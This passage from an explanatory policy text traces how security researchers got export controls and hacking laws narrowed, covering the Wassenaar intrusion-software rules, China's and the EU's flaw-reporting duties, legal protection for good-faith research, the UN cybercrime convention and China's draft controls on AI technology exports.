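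The mix of signatories shows that concern about superintelligence crosses political lines, which could matter to an elected government. It is weaker evidence of what they would accept in practice, because the statement does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or what companies would have to stop doing. Critics object that scientists might never agree, which would make the prohibition permanent. Supporters can answer that drug companies also have to show that a product is safe before selling it. But a regulator can test a drug on volunteers first, and there is no equally accepted test for a system more capable than its examiners.

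No government has adopted the proposed prohibition on superintelligence. AI safety researchers have drafted a treaty that would implement it by limiting computing power, but no state has offered to negotiate on the draft. By contrast, many states are willing to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons, but a few can stop them in the forum where the talks are held.

A milder statement had more visible influence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament. The statement did not require anyone to do anything, which helps to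 explain why the heads of competing companies could sign it and a politician could repeat it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the call for a prohibition, and a prohibition would have stopped some of their own work.

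## Laws that restrict security research, and how researchers changed them

Researchers have had more success correcting laws that obstruct their own work than securing new treaties. Correcting a law often takes only a few changes in wording, and researchers can show officials which everyday task the original wording would forbid.

Laws that restrict security research usually do so because of how they define an attack tool. To convince a product's maker that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Security firms sell tools that launch many exploits at a customer's network to find its weak points. If lawmakers define an attack tool by what it does, the definition also covers the programs these researchers and firms use. Lawmakers could define it by its purpose instead, but an official can't tell from the code what someone means to do with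 it.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree by consensus each December on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that need an export licence. Each state then writes the lists into its own law. In 2013 the group, which then had 41 members, added tools for breaking into computers and for monitoring whole networks, after activists and journalists had traced European surveillance products to governments such as Libya's.

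"Intrusion software" meant software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. The states listed the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The first entry was aimed at the control systems that surveillance companies sell, while the second covered the knowledge needed to write an exploit, regardless of who had it.

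The controls had some effect on the companies they were meant for. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a French firm that sold zero-day exploits to the NSA, said it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. Italy was slower to use its new powers. Emails stolen from the Italian company Hacking Team in July 2015 showed that it had sold spyware to Sudan, but Italy did not revoke the company's general export licence until spring 2016.

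### The American proposal of 2015

European Union states applied the new controls from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, proposed a stricter version. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would require a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything that had or supported zero-day capabilities, and could ask applicants for source code.

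BIS estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to complete, but the wait for an answer mattered more. If a licence took 30 days and the maker then took 90 days to fix the flaw, users would be exposed for a third longer. A researcher might even need a licence to tell a foreign colleague in the same office about a flaw. BIS expected to grant broad licences that would ease the burden. It also admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

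Hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners responded. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) records their fear that the rule would discourage defensive research worldwide. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected to the definition because their protective products also hook into a system and modify its code. EFF (2015), a digital rights organisation, published joint comments by the computer scientist Collin Anderson and several civil liberties groups.

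Some of the warnings were probably exaggerated. Researchers in Europe went on reporting flaws under the original text, and published software was exempt everywhere. But in September 2015, uncertainty about how Japan applied the controls did lead Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a contest there at which researchers were to demonstrate attacks on phones.

### How experts changed the text

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal. A better American rule could not fully solve the problem, because the broad wording came from the international list. The United States therefore asked the other members to renegotiate that wording, and included technical experts from outside government in its delegation. One was Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. In April 2017 BSA, a software industry group, was still asking for controls that would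 "reach only their intended targets" (BSA, 2017).

In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes:

- They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by the narrower phrase "command and control", so that fewer ordinary products fell under the controls.
- They excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.
- They exempted technology that people share in order to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

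The third change helped defenders as well as people who find flaws. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) explains that the old wording could have hindered defenders who share the tools criminals use to control botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Moussouris wrote in The Hill that the experts had wanted to prevent unintended consequences that would disrupt internet defences. The White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, praised the result to CyberScoop.

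The United States published a narrower rule in October 2021 and began applying it in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. To see the difference, suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in Shenzhen and wants to send the company a complete report. The last column follows the answers in BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022).

| Part of the report | Licence under the 2015 proposal? | Licence under the 2021 rule? |
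|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw | Possibly, as unpublished vulnerability research | No |
| Working exploit | Disputed: it was not listed, but companies feared that the rule covered it | No |
| Notes on how to develop the exploit | Yes | No, because the company will use them to fix the flaw |
| Program that generates and delivers exploits | Yes, with refusal likely for a zero-day | No, for the same reason |

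The exemption depends on who receives the material. The researcher would need a licence to send the notes to a friend at another Chinese company who had no part in the repair, unless the work counted as research intended for publication. The researcher would also need one to send the program to a Chinese government agency, even if the agency wanted to fix the flaw. In another of BIS's examples, an American training a corporate partner's defenders in a country on the restricted list needs a licence because government officials from that country plan to attend. American and Chinese incident responders who wanted to practise together as a confidence-building measure could face the same requirement.

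The researchers succeeded partly because they asked for little. They accepted that states could still control the sale of intrusion systems, so governments gave up nothing they valued. No member state wanted to require licences for reports of security flaws, so the consensus rule that blocks talks on autonomous weapons did not block this change. The researchers also had the support of large companies and a formal consultation in which to object.

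It is unclear whether the remaining controls limit the spread of cyber weapons, because a licence requirement only blocks sales that the exporting government opposes. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists, and its government approved NSO's exports. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021.

### Laws that require reports to the state

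Other laws let researchers report a flaw but control who learns of it. Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules encourage researchers to report to the ministry too, and forbid them to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker. If the maker doesn't answer, a Chinese researcher therefore can't report the flaw to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

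The researcher in Ohio could legally report the router's flaw to the company in Shenzhen under the American rule, but the company would have to tell the Chinese government about it two days later. The researcher has no good way to avoid this, because staying silent would leave the router's users exposed.

Officials showed early on that they wanted to hear about flaws quickly. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud employee privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used free software component, to the volunteers who maintained the component, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The next month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. It is unclear whether the 48-hour duty applied, since Alibaba had not made the component.

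There is less evidence that China uses the reports for attacks. In 2023 the researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that also runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the new rules probably explained an increase in Chinese use of zero-days. But Google's analysts attributed seven zero-days used in 2022 to Chinese state groups, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024, which is not a steady rise. These counts omit attacks that nobody noticed, and they don't show where the groups learned of the flaws. China could use the reports for attacks, but nobody outside its government knows how often it does.

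Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports from product makers, but only about severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about such a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

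The number of unfixed flaws that a government knows about at any time is roughly the number reported each year multiplied by the time, in years, each takes to fix. Suppose makers report 2,000 flaws a year and take 90 days to fix each one. The government then knows about 2,000 × 90/365, or about 490, unfixed flaws. If makers had to report only the 1.4 per cent or so that attackers exploit, it would know about seven, and attackers would already know all of them. The narrower duty therefore gives a government far fewer flaws that it could exploit or leak.

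Even so, in October 2023 more than 50 security experts asked the EU to reconsider its draft. They warned that dozens of agencies would have access to a list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or governments could misuse. They also wanted a ban on using the reports to gather intelligence or launch attacks. The final law keeps the 24-hour reporting deadline but lets a national team delay passing on a sensitive report. It does not explicitly ban these uses, so a rival state has to trust that European agencies will use the reports only for defence.

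### Protection for good-faith research

Researchers also risk prosecution under laws against hacking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes access to a computer without authorisation, which can cover researchers who test a system's security without permission as well as criminals. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith research. It defined this as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, carried out in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. The policy does not cover people who find a flaw and demand money to keep quiet about it.

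This is a policy, so a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also does not stop a company from suing or a state prosecutor from bringing charges. Belgium offers researchers more reliable protection because it is written into law. Since 2023, the law has protected researchers who promptly report what they find and do no more than they need to prove the flaw.

American copyright law created another risk because it bans people from getting round the digital locks on software and media. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music protection after the recording industry threatened legal action, though he presented it that same year. Felten and four other academics later petitioned for an exemption for security research. The government granted one in 2015 and has since widened it, but researchers must seek renewal every three years.

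AI has brought a similar dispute over companies' terms of use. A company may close the account of someone who tests its model for dangerous behaviour, because the tests look like misuse. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and others asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people for good-faith testing. In October that year the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on AI bias and other harmful outputs, because it thought the obstacles came mostly from contracts and account bans. Researchers therefore need to persuade companies as well as legislators.

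### The UN cybercrime convention and the reporting norm

The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. During the negotiations, more than 100 security researchers objected that it would require states to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right", even if the person meant no harm. They wanted the offence to require criminal intent. The final text lets states require dishonest intent but does not oblige them to. It also lets states order people with knowledge of a system to help investigators, which critics fear could force researchers to reveal unfixed flaws.

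Diplomats made some concessions in the UN convention. Its article on hacking tools excludes authorised testing, and another article invites states to recognise the work of legitimate security researchers, within the limits of their own laws. Supporters can point out that the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention leaves the intent requirement optional in much the same way, and that security research has grown under it. But the UN convention is open to governments that already prosecute their critics for computer crimes, and an optional safeguard does not help researchers in those countries.

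More than 60 states signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not. States can sign it until 31 December 2026, and it will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification.

The UN has also given researchers some support. In 2015 the expert group that agreed limits on attacking critical infrastructure included a norm that states "should encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. In 2021 a later group added that states could give researchers legal protection. The norm is voluntary and does not specify who should receive a report. China can say that its 48-hour rule encourages reporting, and the United States can say that it encourages reporting while withholding some of the flaws it finds. A norm that governments should use such reports only for defence would address the danger to stability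 more directly, but compliance would be very hard to verify.

### China's draft controls on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The banned technology could have few uses beyond attacking systems and testing defences, but Google and Anthropic use AI-assisted vulnerability discovery to find flaws for repair.

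The draft also covers general models. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds. But *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers already under way.

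Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. The spokesperson also said that companies would get automatic licences for joint research using foreign resources and for work on international standards.

An exemption for published work can make it easier to publish a technique than to share it privately. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a way for AI to produce malware that evades common defences. If the laboratory shared the technique privately with a foreign antivirus company, the ban might apply. The exemption would cover the technique once it was public, though it is unclear from the notice whether publishing it would itself count as an export. The Wassenaar members dealt with a similar problem in 2017 by exempting technology shared with the people responsible for fixing a flaw. Chinese researchers could ask for the same exemption before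 the list becomes final.
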